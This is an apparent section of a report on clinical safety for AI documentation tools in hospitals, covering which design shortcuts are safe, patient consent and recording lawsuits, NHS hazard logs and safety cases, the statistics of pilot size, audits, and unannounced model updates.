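The model that writes the draft and the model that checks it can also rely on the same faulty source. If the speech recogniser had missed the woman's answer about penicillin, the transcript would not mention her allergy, and both claim checking and fact listing would pass the draft. No model could find the error from the transcript alone; finding it would require the recording, an older record of the allergy, or a question to the patient.

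### Does a "checked" label make clinicians read less?

*Verifiable by Construction* cites research suggesting that readers treat the mere presence of citations as proof, and the evidence on automation bias suggests the same. Nobody seems to have tested for this effect directly on clinical notes. A simple calculation shows when the effect would matter.

Suppose 150 drafts each have an omission, and doctors catch a third of them and sign the other 100. A checker that finds 24.6% of omissions leaves 113. If doctors still catch a third of those, only 75 faulty notes get through. If they stop looking because a note is labelled as checked, all 113 get through, which is worse than having no checker. The checker reduces the number of faulty notes only if doctors still catch more than about 12% of the omissions it misses.

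The risk is much smaller for false statements, because the software finds a larger share of them than most doctors do. In *CARE*'s tests, it flagged 88% of the unsupported sentences that clinicians had identified. A doctor who stopped looking for false statements altogether might still sign off on fewer of them than before.

A single "checked" badge is therefore a poor design, because it covers both a task that software does fairly well and one it does badly. A label such as "statements compared with the transcript, missing facts not checked" would show the doctor what is left to check.

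## Which shortcuts are safe for designers to take?

A designer can safely leave out a step if the errors it would have caught do little harm, or if somebody will almost certainly notice them before anyone acts on them. By this test, using a general model with no medical training is usually safe, but filling gaps in a note with likely values is not. The safety of most other shortcuts depends on the document and on who signs it.

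### Five questions

Anyone who wants to drop a test, safeguard or step can ask:

1. How bad is the worst likely error?
2. Can the signer see it in the draft?
3. Does the signer know the case independently?
4. Does the signer have the time and a reason to look?
5. Can the error be undone before anyone acts on it?

These questions draw on the evidence about errors, checking and responsibility. No regulator has adopted them as a standard, and nobody has tested whether designers who ask them build safer tools.

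The word "likely" matters, because almost any text about a patient could in theory contribute to a death. A designer should judge what is likely from errors that auditors have found in similar documents, such as a missing allergy or a planned test recorded as done.

The signer will catch an error only if the answers to questions 2, 3 and 4 are all yes. Being able to undo the error is a separate protection. If the worst likely error is a nuisance, either the signer's check or the chance to undo it is enough. If it could seriously injure someone, the designer needs both, because doctors who had a patient's message in front of them still missed the error in about two-thirds of faulty drafts. If one of the two is missing, the designer has to replace the dropped step with another safeguard.

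### Three documents

| Question | Letter asking an insurer to pay for a knee scan | Clinic note signed by the doctor who held the visit | Discharge medication list signed by a doctor who met the patient that day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst likely error | The insurer refuses or delays the scan | A missing allergy or a wrong dose | A stopped medicine listed as continuing, or a wrong dose |
| Can the signer see it? | Usually, as the letter contains few facts | False statements often, omissions less so | Rarely, as a wrong list looks like a right one |
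| Does the signer know the case? | Yes | Yes, if they sign soon after the visit | Hardly |
| Time and a reason to look? | Time, but little reason to correct errors that help the claim | A minute or two, and the patient may come back to them | Little time, with other patients waiting |
| Can it be undone? | Yes, with a corrected letter or an appeal | Often, unless a prescription or letter goes out the same day | Barely, as the patient may take the tablets that evening |

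A doctor checking the insurance letter may have a reason to leave an error in it. If the draft says that the patient has had six weeks of physiotherapy when they have had two, correcting it could lead the insurer to refuse the scan. The designer can leave out source links for most of the letter, but the software should copy treatment dates from the record instead of letting the model write them. A letter about an urgent cancer drug would need more care, because a delay could do serious harm.

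The designer can leave out sentence-by-sentence source links in the clinic note, because the doctor remembers the conversation. The compulsory allergy field and a prompt to sign soon after the visit have to stay.

The discharge medication list does badly on all five questions. According to *Decoding Clinician Authorial Style*, patients are especially vulnerable to harm from medicines in the first 72 hours after leaving hospital. Carenzo and colleagues point out that a single clinician often compiles the summary, although there may be no clinician who saw everything that happened. In *Harm Reduction Strategies for Thoughtful Use of Large Language Models*, Moëll and Sand Aronsson invent a case in which the model lists a discontinued medicine as continued. A rushed junior doctor skims the summary and signs it, the family doctor keeps prescribing the medicine, and the patient ends up back in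 hospital.

A designer should probably not let a language model write the medication list in a discharge summary. Ordinary software can copy the current prescriptions from the hospital's prescribing system, compare them with the list from admission, and ask the doctor to explain each difference. This takes the doctor longer than approving a finished list, but the model can still draft the rest of the summary.

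### A general model without medical training

Training a model on medical text is expensive and seems to add little for drafting. *MedMeta* (2026) tested models on writing the conclusions of medical research reviews. MedGemma, a medical version of Google's Gemma, did better than the general version when both relied on memory, but there was no statistically significant difference when both received source documents. A model that drafts a note has a transcript or record to work from, so the medical facts in its memory matter less.

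Medical training can make a model worse. In *“Small” Large Language Models in the Hospital*, Xu, Pythoud and colleagues (2026) tested six small open models on real French-language records from Lausanne University Hospital. When the models translated 20 discharge letters into English, clinicians found fabrications in 55% of the translations by Meditron3-Phi4, a medical model. Phi4, the general model it is based on, ranked highest on an automatic measure. *Hallucination in Medical Imaging AI* (2026) reports a similar gap in a different field, where the median rate of answers without fabrications was 76.6% for general models and 51.3% for medical ones.

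Training a model on medical text may also make its errors harder to see. Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?*, trained eight small general models on German medical text and tested each at 18 points during training. An LLM judge's preference for the new answers reached 90% of its eventual gain after a median of 1.7 billion tokens, while scores on medical exam questions took 3.5 billion to reach the same point. Only six models allowed a direct comparison, so the difference could be chance. If it is real, a partly trained model can sound like a doctor before its knowledge catches up, and a signer who relies on odd phrasing to spot mistakes will miss more of them.

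Other evidence favours specialised tools. Kocaman, Kaya and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical Large Language Model Evaluation by Expert Review (CLEVER)*, report that doctors preferred a small medical model to OpenAI's GPT-4o 45% to 92% more often on factuality, clinical relevance and conciseness. But John Snow Labs, which built the medical model, also ran the test. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), American doctors rated OpenEvidence, a specialised tool for clinical questions, above GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8, and found its answers easier to verify. The questions came from OpenEvidence, while an earlier study that favoured general tools took its questions from a corporate version of ChatGPT. Each kind of tool may do best on the questions its own users ask. Answering questions is also a different task from drafting.

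Designers would probably gain more by improving the information they give the model. In *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested 34 models on 200 multiple-choice radiology questions under six conditions, including no extra material and search results. The condition accounted for 45% of the variation in high-risk errors, and the model family for 8%. High-risk errors fell from 12.0% to 2.6% when the model received a short explanation written by a doctor. No hospital could match that, because the doctor already knew the right answer when writing the explanation. With ordinary search results, the rate fell only to 9.6%.

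A general model still has to be good enough for the task. None of the small models tested in Lausanne, general or medical, summarised discharge letters well, and they were far worse at finding names and other identifying details than an older type of program trained only for that.

### Source links, single clicks and batch approval

Source links are optional when the clinician signing the document remembers the facts, but close to essential when they don't, as with the summary of a three-week hospital stay.

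One-click approval of a single draft is mostly harmless if the whole text is on the screen. Designers sometimes add a second click, such as a checkbox labelled "I have read this note and accept responsibility". In the experiment on choosing job applicants, reminding people of their responsibility didn't make them check more, so the checkbox probably does little for safety and adds a second of work.

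Batch approval is much more dangerous. Reading 20 notes of 300 words at 240 words a minute takes 25 minutes, but approving them all with one button takes a second. Batch approval also encourages doctors to leave the notes until evening, when they remember less of each visit and so have less of their own knowledge to check the notes against.

Batch approval may also cause legal trouble. A supplier that builds an "approve all" button will find it harder to argue that it intends clinicians to review each draft, as they do in all the MHRA's examples of scribes that aren't medical devices. *Rhode Island's new AI and healthcare privacy law* (Data Protection Report, 2026) quotes a rule, in force since 16 June 2026, that requires providers who document visits with AI to review the result for accuracy. A doctor there who approved a batch of notes unread would be breaking it.

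A hospital could still allow batch approval for documents that can hardly hurt anyone, such as letters confirming that patients attended their appointments.

### Drafting every reply and filling every gap

If a tool drafts a reply to every message, its designer doesn't have to decide which messages need a draft. But the extra drafts take up staff time, as the earlier estimate for the New York health system suggested. Doctors may also check less carefully, because a doctor who reads a calm draft before thinking about the message starts from the model's answer. In the portal experiment, most of the physicians missed the error in a draft that treated a child's ketoacidosis as a stomach virus.

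Drafting replies only on request avoids much of this, and so does a filter that picks out routine messages for drafting. The filter's mistakes need not be dangerous, because if it wrongly withholds a draft, the doctor still reads the message and writes the reply. But the filter must never hide or delay a message, because then nobody would see the mistake in time.

Filling gaps with likely values is a much worse shortcut. The values are chosen to be plausible, so the signer can't see that they are guesses, and some of them concern allergies and doses. de Marco (2025), in *Lawsuit claims Sharp HealthCare secretly recorded exam room conversations without patient consent*, reports another alleged example from a lawsuit against Sharp HealthCare, a hospital group in San Diego. The plaintiffs allege that the scribe Abridge automatically wrote in patients' notes that they "were advised" of the recording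 and had "consented", even when nobody had asked them. The court hasn't ruled on whether this happened. If it did, the software made up the record that would have shown whether staff had asked for consent.

Software can safely fill in a value it looks up, such as the patient's date of birth. When it has nothing to look up, it should write "not established". British suppliers can't cite device law as a reason not to do this, because the MHRA accepts that a scribe can remind the clinician about potentially missing data and still be an administrative product.

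### Checking a sample, testing on invented cases and deleting the audio

Some hospitals may be tempted to have clinicians check only a sample of drafts and let the rest go straight into the record. This is reasonable only if an error in an unchecked document would do little harm. As an addition to sign-off, sampling is useful, but a small random sample easily misses rare errors. If 1% of notes contain a particular dangerous error, the chance that 50 randomly chosen notes contain none is:

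*0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 61%*

A hospital would need about 300 notes to have a 95% chance of including at least one.

A sample works better if it concentrates on difficult cases. Wind and colleagues found that between 53% and 97% of the models in the radiology test got each of the 15 questions with the most high-risk errors wrong. Suppose a clinic has 1,000 visits, 50 of them with an interpreter, and all ten notes with a dangerous error come from those 50. A random sample of 50 notes would include, on average, 0.5 notes with a dangerous error. If reviewers took 25 of their 50 notes from visits with an interpreter, the average would be five.

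Invented test cases raise no privacy problem, and they let the designer include a rare trap with a known right answer. But a model can pass an easy test and fail at the actual work. Xu and colleagues hid two sentences in real discharge letters, one saying that a dinosaur was called Jackson and the other that Jackson was purple, then asked the models what colour the dinosaur was. The best model scored 99.8% on a measure that penalises both missed and false answers. When the models had to find the side effects of cancer immunotherapy in 400 real letters, the best score on a similar measure was 35%.

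Designers also tend to test for problems they have already thought of. In the three-scribe audit, notes on the team's own scripts had far fewer errors than notes on the British recordings, although the recordings also used actors as patients. Kocaman and colleagues cite a review of 519 studies of language models in health care, only 5% of which used real patient data. Invented cases are a good way to reject a bad tool early, but a hospital shouldn't approve a tool on that evidence alone.

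Deleting the audio can make errors in a note impossible to confirm later, though it doesn't cause them. Lawyers give hospitals several reasons to delete it soon. Foley & Lardner's *AI Transcription Tools in Health Care* warns that saved conversations can resurface in audits and lawsuits. McDermott's *All about AI scribes* adds that busy doctors may put off finishing a note if they know there is a recording. Patients usually can't rely on getting a copy. The AMA's *Patients don’t have right to ambient AI recordings, court says* reports that a Washington judge in the Raphael dispute treated the audio as administrative material, much like a doctor's handwritten jottings.

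A reasonable compromise is to keep the audio until the doctor has signed and the patient has had time to read the letter, and then delete it. Deleting it at sign-off is too early, because the people who noticed false diagnoses in the cases above did so afterwards. Sharp told the plaintiff that his recording could stay on the supplier's servers for about a month. No study shows that a month is the right period, but it would give many patients time to object.

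### Consent

Hospitals might also rush asking patients for permission to record them. The person who signs the note can't tell from the draft that this happened, and nobody can undo it once the patient has spoken and the audio has been sent elsewhere.

YouGov surveyed 4,039 adults for Healthwatch England in April 2026. It found that 81% wanted professionals to tell them about an AI scribe and ask for consent before using it. Another 11% didn't want to give consent every time but wanted to be able to opt out. Of the 2,795 people who had an appointment in the past year, nearly 90% weren't aware of a scribe being used. Many of those appointments probably didn't involve one, so this figure doesn't measure how often patients were recorded without their knowledge.

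How people felt about a scribe depended heavily on the subject:

| Subject of the appointment | Comfortable with a scribe |
|---|---|
| Routine health check | 48% |
| Sexual health | 29% |
| Mental health | 28% |
| Domestic abuse | 23% |

Using a scribe without asking the patient can damage care as well as trust. One patient who learned of a scribe only afterwards told Healthwatch England that they would not have shared some of what they told the GP. If such patients expect hidden recording next time, they may hold back, and checking the note against the transcript won't reveal what they left out. Asking can have a similar effect, because a patient who agrees reluctantly may also say less. Healthwatch England suggests letting patients have the scribe switched off for sensitive topics.

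English rules require less than most people in the poll wanted. NHS staff don't need opt-in consent to use an AI scribe, because it supports the patient's direct care, but official guidance says they should tell patients at the start. Rhode Island requires notice and written consent for AI in recorded therapy sessions, according to Nixon Peabody's *Rhode Island joins states regulating AI in healthcare* (2026). In California, mental health professionals at the health care provider Kaiser have called for more safeguards on a tool that records appointments (CapRadio's *Your medical provider might be recording your mental health care visits*, 2026).

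California requires everyone in a confidential conversation to agree before anyone records it, and patients there have sued several providers. Those suing Sharp estimate that it may have recorded more than 100,000 patients. Feldesman's *Health Care Providers Face Lawsuit Over Use of AI Note-Taking Platform* reports that patients sued Sutter Health and MemorialCare in April 2026 under state privacy laws and the federal Wiretap Act. Sutter had announced its rollout of AI note-taking two years earlier, according to Paubox's *Sutter and Memorial Care face lawsuit over AI recording of patient visits*, so a gap in the consent procedure could have affected many visits before anyone challenged it.

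Similar suits followed elsewhere in November. *Wiretapping class action targets AI in the doctor's office* (O'Brien, 2026) describes one in Pennsylvania involving Allegheny Health Network. In Ohio, a parent says that Dayton Children's Hospital never mentioned the scribe, and alleges that the supplier used children's recordings to improve its product. *Children's hospital sued for allegedly sharing patient conversations to train AI model* (Van Alstin) reports that the hospital strongly disputes the claims. All four suits concern Abridge, but that may only reflect how many hospitals use it.

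These are allegations, and lawyers have financial reasons to bring such cases. The law firm Alston & Bird compares them with suits over tracking software on hospital websites, where plaintiffs used the threat of fixed damages to obtain settlements. It also warns that complying with HIPAA, the American health privacy law, isn't a complete defence, and advises hospitals to inform spouses and carers in the room too.

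If asking patients properly for consent takes 15 seconds a visit, a doctor who sees 20 patients a day would spend five minutes on it, close to a third of the 16 minutes saved in the large American cohort. Hospitals can shorten the conversation by explaining the scribe when the patient books, as Healthwatch England recommends, but they shouldn't rely on a form signed once. A lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, unrelated to the record vendor Epic) says in the center's *Does AI belong in the exam room?* (2026) that patients should give consent separately from other paperwork and be able to withdraw that consent, and that asking "once every 10 years is not enough."

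### Tools the hospital didn't approve

Staff take shortcuts of their own. About a fifth of the doctors who answered the Royal College of Physicians' question on personal tools were using their own ambient scribe. In another invented case from Moëll and Sand Aronsson, a specialist puzzled by a rare illness removes the patient's name and pastes the details into a public chatbot on a personal phone. The combination of symptoms, results and background could still identify the patient. Even if the specialist checks the answer perfectly, nobody can take the information back. The hospital also has no log of what the chatbot wrote, so it can't learn from any errors.

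The usual response is a ban. Thompson Coburn's *Compliance considerations and practical guidance for deploying AI scribes in healthcare* advises organisations to remind staff during training that they may use only approved scribes. Moëll and Sand Aronsson argue that an outright ban is probably impractical and risks leading to secret, unsupervised use. They borrow the idea of harm reduction from public health, where needle exchanges try to prevent infections among people who inject drugs without first requiring them to stop.

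The comparison has limits. A hospital has more power to stop the behaviour than a needle exchange does, because it employs its doctors, can block websites on its computers and can discipline people. Tolerating public chatbots would also expose patients to a risk they never agreed to. Moëll and Sand Aronsson offer an argument and invented examples, but no evidence that their approach leads to fewer privacy breaches or errors.

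Hospitals can offer staff an approved tool that is almost as quick to open as a phone, much as needle exchanges provide clean needles. When a hospital in Brussels gave all its staff a chatbot on its own servers, more than 1,000 people used it within five months. A ban on putting patient details into public tools is much easier to defend once staff have an alternative. Hospitals should also let staff report past use without punishment, or they will not find out which notes came from an unapproved tool.

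### When safeguards do harm

Safeguards can hurt patients too, if they delay a useful tool or make it too slow to use. Doctors then keep their old workload and still make mistakes from writing in a hurry. Writing without such a tool also takes time. *Decoding Clinician Authorial Style* cites an average of 8.1 minutes to dictate a clinical summary and a median of 29.2 minutes to transcribe and edit it.

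The Imperial comparison suggests how much harm delay could do. Reviewers gave the plan a harm score of 3 or more in 51.5% of clinicians' summaries and 26.8% of the AI ones. If those rates applied at a hospital with 1,000 discharges a month, spending six extra months on tests would send about 1,480 more patients home with a potentially harmful plan in their summary. This is a serious argument against making hospitals wait for perfect evidence.

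The case for the discharge tool is weaker than the number makes it seem. The harm scores are reviewers' opinions about old cases, not counts of injuries. Doctors also learn about a patient by writing the summary, and may check less once a model writes it. The hospital could begin with insurance letters and short clinic notes while it tested the discharge tool.

Safeguards also differ greatly in how much time they take. Suppose a scribe saves a minute on a note, but an allergy field takes 5 seconds, confirming new medicines takes 10 seconds, and asking for consent takes 15 seconds. Together, these three safeguards use half the time saved. If the hospital also required doctors to read the whole transcript, they would lose far more time than the scribe saves.

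Designers who need to save doctors time should first remove slow safeguards that catch few errors, such as reminders of responsibility and highlighting that covers most of the record. Keeping them all could even increase the risk, because doctors who find the approved tool too slow may use an unapproved one on their phones.

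## How can a hospital show that a tool is safe and stays safe?

A hospital can list the ways a drafting tool could hurt a patient, test the safeguards against each one, and test again when the tool changes. English standards already call for this, but hardly anyone outside the hospital checks the results. These steps can't prove that the tool will never make a dangerous mistake, and most pilots are far too small to rule out rare, serious errors.

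### Safety cases and hazard logs

A hazard is a possible source of harm, such as an allergy missing from a note. NHS England's *What is digital clinical safety assurance?* describes the two main documents, the hazard log and the safety case. The hazard log lists each hazard with its possible effect on patients, the controls that prevent it or limit the harm, and a rating of the risk. The safety case is an argument, based on the log and other evidence, that the system is safe enough to release for a stated use. A safety case for a scribe in a quiet clinic therefore doesn't cover the same scribe on an intensive care round.

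Two NHS standards set out this work, DCB0129 for suppliers and DCB0160 for the hospitals and practices that use their software. The supplier has to give the hospital its safety case report, according to the AI and Digital Regulations Service's *DCB standards vs ISO 14971*. The hospital then adds the hazards of its own wards, such as noisy rooms or a template that its doctors have rewritten.

Both standards require a clinical safety officer, a senior clinician who is registered with a body such as the General Medical Council and trained in clinical risk management. The officer oversees workshops on what could go wrong, judges the evidence for each control, and reviews the log and the safety case. *Electronic prescribing and medicines administration*, a May 2026 report by England's Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), explains that the officer sets out the risks but the hospital's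 executives decide whether to accept them.

The current versions, DCB0129 4.2 and DCB0160 3.2, date from 2018, four years before the release of ChatGPT. In NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, all 11 focus groups that discussed the standards in 2025 found important gaps, including in the governance of AI. A public consultation on the standards and their revision closed on 11 September 2026, according to NHS England's *Clinical Risk Management*.

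For now, hospitals only have to "have regard to" the standards, although people often call them mandatory. Recent changes in the law mean that future versions could require both hospitals and suppliers to comply.

### The American equivalent

The nearest American equivalent is voluntary guidance published in September 2025 by the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI). *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare* tells hospitals to ask suppliers how they tested a tool, to monitor it locally and to report safety problems confidentially to an independent organisation.

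The Joint Commission turned this into a certification programme in June 2026 (Digital Health Insights, *Joint Commission launches responsible AI use certification*, 2026). That July, Hackensack Meridian Health announced that it was the first health network to be certified (*HMH Becomes First Health System to Earn Responsible Use of AI*, 2026). The programme assesses a hospital's governance, monitoring and training, and does not certify individual products (Healthcare Innovation, *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*). A certificate therefore doesn't show that the hospital's scribe rarely omits an allergy, whereas a good English safety case would have to address that hazard directly.

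The American guidance recommends frequent checks for tools that inform clinical decisions, while tools that simply help with documentation "can be checked periodically". This is too relaxed for discharge summaries, which are documentation but also guide what the next doctor prescribes. The guidance also includes a better test, based on how close a tool is to decisions about care and what could go wrong if it performed badly.

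### An allergy missing from the note

The safety officer rates a hazard by combining how bad the harm could be with how likely it is. In the risk matrix from the NHS's *Core Information Standard*, a single death counts as "major" severity. A hazard with major severity and low likelihood scores 3 out of 5, which the hospital may accept only if reducing the risk further is impractical. If the likelihood is very low, the hazard scores 2, which is tolerable if the cost of reducing the risk further would outweigh the benefit.

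Here is how a weak log and a better one might deal with a missing allergy:

| Part of the log | Weak entry | Better entry |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Allergy omitted from note | The same |
| Cause | AI error | Inaudible answer, a template with no allergy heading, or a model that leaves the answer out |
| Effect | Incorrect record | A later prescriber gives the drug, and the patient has a severe or fatal reaction |
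| Controls | Clinician reviews | Compulsory allergy field, comparison with the allergy list in the electronic record, clinician reviews |
| Severity | Major | Major |
| Likelihood | Very low | Low until tests show that the controls work |
| Remaining risk | 2 | 3, with a named person and a date for the tests |

The weak log looks safer because it assumes that doctors notice the omission. Suppose a hospital produces 100,000 AI-drafted notes a year, 1% of the drafts omit a serious drug allergy, and one in every 500 such omissions that reach a signed note leads to a patient receiving the drug. These numbers are invented, but they show how much depends on the assumption about review:

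| Assumption | Omissions in signed notes per year | Patients given the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors catch 99% | 10 | One every 50 years |
| Doctors catch a third | 667 | Four every three years |
| The allergy field and list catch 95%, and doctors catch a third of the rest | 33 | One every 15 years |

The experiment with portal messages suggests that a third is more realistic than 99%. "Clinician reviews" is also hard to test, because it leaves out what the clinician should compare the note with, and when. By contrast, a hospital can easily test whether the software leaves the allergy field marked "not established" when a patient's answer is inaudible.

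The reasoning can also be circular. The supplier's log may list the clinician's review as the safeguard against the omission, while the hospital's log lists the supplier's testing. Both documents can look complete even though nobody has measured how many omissions get through.

The matrix defines likelihood vaguely. Harm to four patients in three years is about one case for every 75,000 notes, which seems "negligible" and would score 2. But in any given year the hospital would more likely than not harm at least one patient this way, which could score 4 or even 5. A safety officer should state whether a rating applies to one note or to a year of notes.

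A missing or wrong allergy record can kill. HSSIB recounts how staff recorded penicillin allergies as allergies to penicillamine, a different drug that appears next to penicillin in alphabetical menus. Some of these patients then received penicillin-based antibiotics, and at least one died. A hospital pharmacist had reported the problem in 2019, but the national alert came only in 2025. No language model was involved, and a doctor glancing at the screen would have seen an allergy that looked right.

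### What a pilot can prove

Suppose a hospital checks *n* notes in a pilot and finds no severe error. If severe errors affect a share *p* of all notes, the chance of *n* clean notes in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest error rate still compatible with this result, at the usual 95% confidence level, is the one for which that chance is 5%:

*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n*

So after 100 clean notes, up to 3% of notes could still have a severe error. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, the hospital would need about 30,000 clean notes. If it took five minutes to check each note, the work would grow as follows:

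| Clean notes | Highest plausible rate | Severe errors per 100,000 notes at that rate | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 3,000 | 8 hours |
| 300 | 1% | 1,000 | 25 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 | 250 hours |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 | 2,500 hours |

NHS England limits pilots of ambient scribes to four months and does not exempt them from its standards. Twenty clinicians who each see 20 patients a day would produce 32,000 notes in 80 working days, so a pilot could generate enough notes. The hospital would struggle to check them, because the checking would take 2,500 hours, well over a year's work for one person.

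Even these figures assume that reviewers find every severe error. If they find only half, the upper limit doubles to 6/*n*, which is 6% when reviewers find no severe errors in 100 notes. The calculation also assumes that the pilot resembles later use. Thirty thousand notes from enthusiastic doctors in quiet rooms give little evidence of the error rate in consultations with an interpreter.

If one severe error turns up in *n* notes, the upper limit on the true rate is about 4.7/*n*, so one error in 300 notes is compatible with a true rate of up to 1.6%. A hospital should decide before the pilot what result would make it stop, because otherwise it will be tempted to explain the error away.

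A hospital can test for rare hazards more easily by simulating the situations in which they could occur. For example, it could record 60 simulated consultations in which the patient clearly mentions a drug allergy. If all 60 draft notes include the allergy, the scribe probably omits fewer than 5% of clearly stated allergies. This test takes hours instead of months, but simulated patients speak more clearly than real ones, so the result wouldn't apply to allergies that a patient mumbles.

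A pilot also provides evidence only about the version it tested. Ahmad and colleagues report that after the first test at Guy's and St Thomas', the company behind the cancer app changed the software and planned a second test before launch. The company was right to plan another test before launch, because the first couldn't show whether the changes had worked.

### Silent running and staged release

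In silent running, the tool produces drafts while doctors write their own notes as usual. Nobody uses the drafts to treat patients, so the hospital can look for errors without exposing anyone to them. Reviewers can also compare both the draft and the doctor's note with the recording to see whether the tool makes more mistakes than the doctors do.

It saves no time, though, and the hospital still has to tell patients about the recording. It also doesn't show whether doctors catch the tool's mistakes, because nobody signs the drafts. To find that out, the hospital needs a staged release, in which a few clinicians start using the drafts and others join only if the results are good enough.

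For example, five doctors might start by using the tool for short clinic notes, while a second person checks each of the first 300 notes. If the rate of severe errors stays below the agreed limit, the hospital could extend the tool to 50 doctors and check one note in ten. Discharge summaries would come later and start with their own silent run. If the hospital randomly chooses which departments go first, as the Wisconsin researchers did with clinicians, it can compare errors and time in those departments with the ones still waiting.

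### Audits and edit rates

NHS England expects hospitals to audit their notes after a tool is released, and to collect and analyse monitoring data independently of the supplier. This is sensible because a supplier may see how much text doctors change, but not whether the patient really had an allergy.

The best measure is the share of signed notes that contain an error, because other people act on signed notes. To find out how well doctors check the drafts, the auditor also needs the original drafts and the recordings or transcripts. A hospital that deletes recordings soon after sign-off therefore has to choose its audit sample before deleting them.

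Hospitals can count edits far more cheaply, but the numbers are easy to misread. Suppose doctors edited 40% of drafts in the first month and only 15% in the sixth. A manager might conclude that the drafts had improved. An audit of 200 notes from each month could tell a less comfortable story:

| | First month | Sixth month |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts edited | 40% | 15% |
| Drafts with an error | 60 of 200 | 40 of 200 |
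| Signed notes with an error | 40 of 200 | 36 of 200 |
| Share of faulty drafts that doctors missed | 67% | 90% |

In this invented example, the drafts improved but the doctors checked them less, so patients gained almost nothing. Either change could explain the fall in edits. Setting a minimum edit rate in response would be a mistake, because doctors could meet it with trivial edits such as moving commas.

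The time between opening and signing a draft is a little more informative. A signature after ten seconds shows that the doctor didn't read the whole draft, but a doctor who signs after three minutes may have read it carefully or taken a phone call.

A hospital can use an LLM judge to pick out suspicious notes for auditors to check. The auditors should also check some notes that the judge passed, in case it misses the same kinds of errors as the model that drafted the notes.

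### What clinicians report

Clinicians' comments are useful for identifying the kinds of error that occur but are a poor measure of their frequency. Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes*, studied comments that doctors at a large American hospital system left in the scribe Abridge between June 2024 and October 2025. The 470 doctors used it in 50,123 visits and left 467 comments, fewer than one for every 100 visits.

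Only 55 doctors commented, and one of them wrote 151 of the comments. The researchers used software to group the comments by topic and removed 77 that weren't about safety. Of the remaining 390, the largest group (18.5%) was about medicines, including wrong names, wrong doses and vague instructions for reducing a dose. Another 9.5% were about mix-ups over who had said what or who was in the room.

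The second-largest group (17.2%) was about sleep medicine. It seems to reflect a single sleep specialist who commented a lot, so it doesn't mean that the scribe is especially bad at sleep medicine. A hospital that ranked its departments by number of comments could investigate a department just because one of its doctors comments often.

Dai and colleagues stress that a lack of reported errors doesn't mean a tool is safe, since doctors may correct an error without reporting it. If clear errors were as common as in the audit of three scribes, about 15,700 of these drafts would have contained one, or roughly 40 for every safety comment. This is only a rough guide because the products and standards differ.

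The comments are still valuable for the hazard log. A safety officer who had never thought of dose-reduction instructions as a hazard could add them to the log after reading a single complaint. A person should read the comments, at least while there are only a few hundred. When the researchers' software first grouped them, it set aside 148 as noise, although these clearly included safety problems.

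National reporting captures even less. HSJ (2026), a magazine for health service managers, found that the MHRA had received only five reports about scribes through its Yellow Card system in the 12 months to the start of May. The reporting website listed only three of the 23 suppliers registered with NHS England, and the MHRA added the other 20 after HSJ asked about them. But Yellow Card accepts only problems with medical devices, according to HSSIB, and most note-writing scribes have not counted as devices since July. Hospitals can still report incidents to the NHS's general system, Learn From Patient Safety Events. HSSIB searched that system for problems with electronic prescribing and found 127 reports, many too incomplete to show what part the software had played.

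### Updates that arrive without notice

A supplier can replace the model behind a scribe without changing anything on the doctor's screen. The new model may be better on average but leave out something the old one always included. Even a change of instructions can make the notes worse, as happened in one of the experiments with GPT-4.

Hospitals don't always get the information they need to respond to software changes. Staff told HSSIB that suppliers of prescribing software sometimes sent a release note with an upgrade but no updated safety case. Joint Commission and CHAI advise hospitals to arrange for suppliers to tell them about changes that might require an extra check. That helps only if the supplier knows about the change, and a supplier that rents its model from another company may not.

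A hospital can check for changes itself by keeping a fixed set of recordings, with a list of the facts each note must include, and running them through the scribe every week and after every announced update. For example, with 200 recordings, the old version might omit an important fact in 30 notes and the new one in 40. Two separate samples of 200 notes could easily differ that much by chance. But because both versions used the same recordings, the hospital can compare them on just the recordings where their results differ. If the new version fails on 15 that the old one got right and succeeds on five that the old one got wrong, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance only about 4% of the time.

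The hospital should not share these recordings with the supplier, which might tune the product to them. It should also store the scribe's version number with every draft, so that auditors can tell whether errors began with an update. The contract should let the hospital delay an update or return to the old version. Otherwise, if the hospital finds a problem, its only remedy may be to switch the scribe off.

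Model updates also limit how low an error rate a hospital can demonstrate. If it audits 1,000 notes between updates and finds no severe errors, it can show that the severe error rate is below about 0.3%. After the next update, it can no longer rely on that result. Controls that don't depend on the model, such as checking notes against the record's allergy list, are much less affected by updates.

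### Who checks the safety case?

Often nobody outside the hospital checks whether a tool meets the safety standards. HSSIB investigated how hospitals buy electronic prescribing software and learn from its failures, and found no national oversight or enforcement of the standards. Staff at NHS England thought that the Care Quality Commission, which inspects hospitals, was responsible for checking compliance. The commission told investigators that it didn't enforce the standards and was unlikely to assess a safety case, because doing so takes technical skills.

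Suppliers on the national purchasing list for prescribing software certify themselves, as do those on NHS England's register of scribes. Even so, investigators found buyers who assumed that a product on the list was good or safe. Some suppliers refused to share documents before the hospital signed a contract, citing confidentiality or intellectual property. After signing, the hospital had little power to demand them.

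Safety officers may also lack the time to do the job properly. One person told the investigators that when their hospital bought its software, "the only thing that mattered was the price".

Responsibility becomes especially unclear when a hospital adapts the software. Several suppliers said they were responsible for its safety only until the hospital configured it. In civil aviation, the manufacturer has to approve changes to safety-critical software. HSSIB describes how Felicity, a four-year-old, received ten times the intended dose of a blood thinner on five occasions after a hospital had adapted its adult prescribing system for children. A later scan showed a new bleed in her brain. Editing a scribe's template is a much smaller change, but a doctor who deletes the allergy heading to shorten the note may remove a control that the supplier's safety case relies on.

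A tool's safety depends heavily on the hospital's own choices. HSSIB cites a national testing programme, ePRaSE, in which the same company's prescribing software protected patients from prescribing errors much better in some hospitals than in others. A supplier's safety case therefore can't replace the hospital's. ePRaSE is also a model for testing AI scribes, because it tests the software as each hospital has set it up instead of relying on the supplier's declaration.

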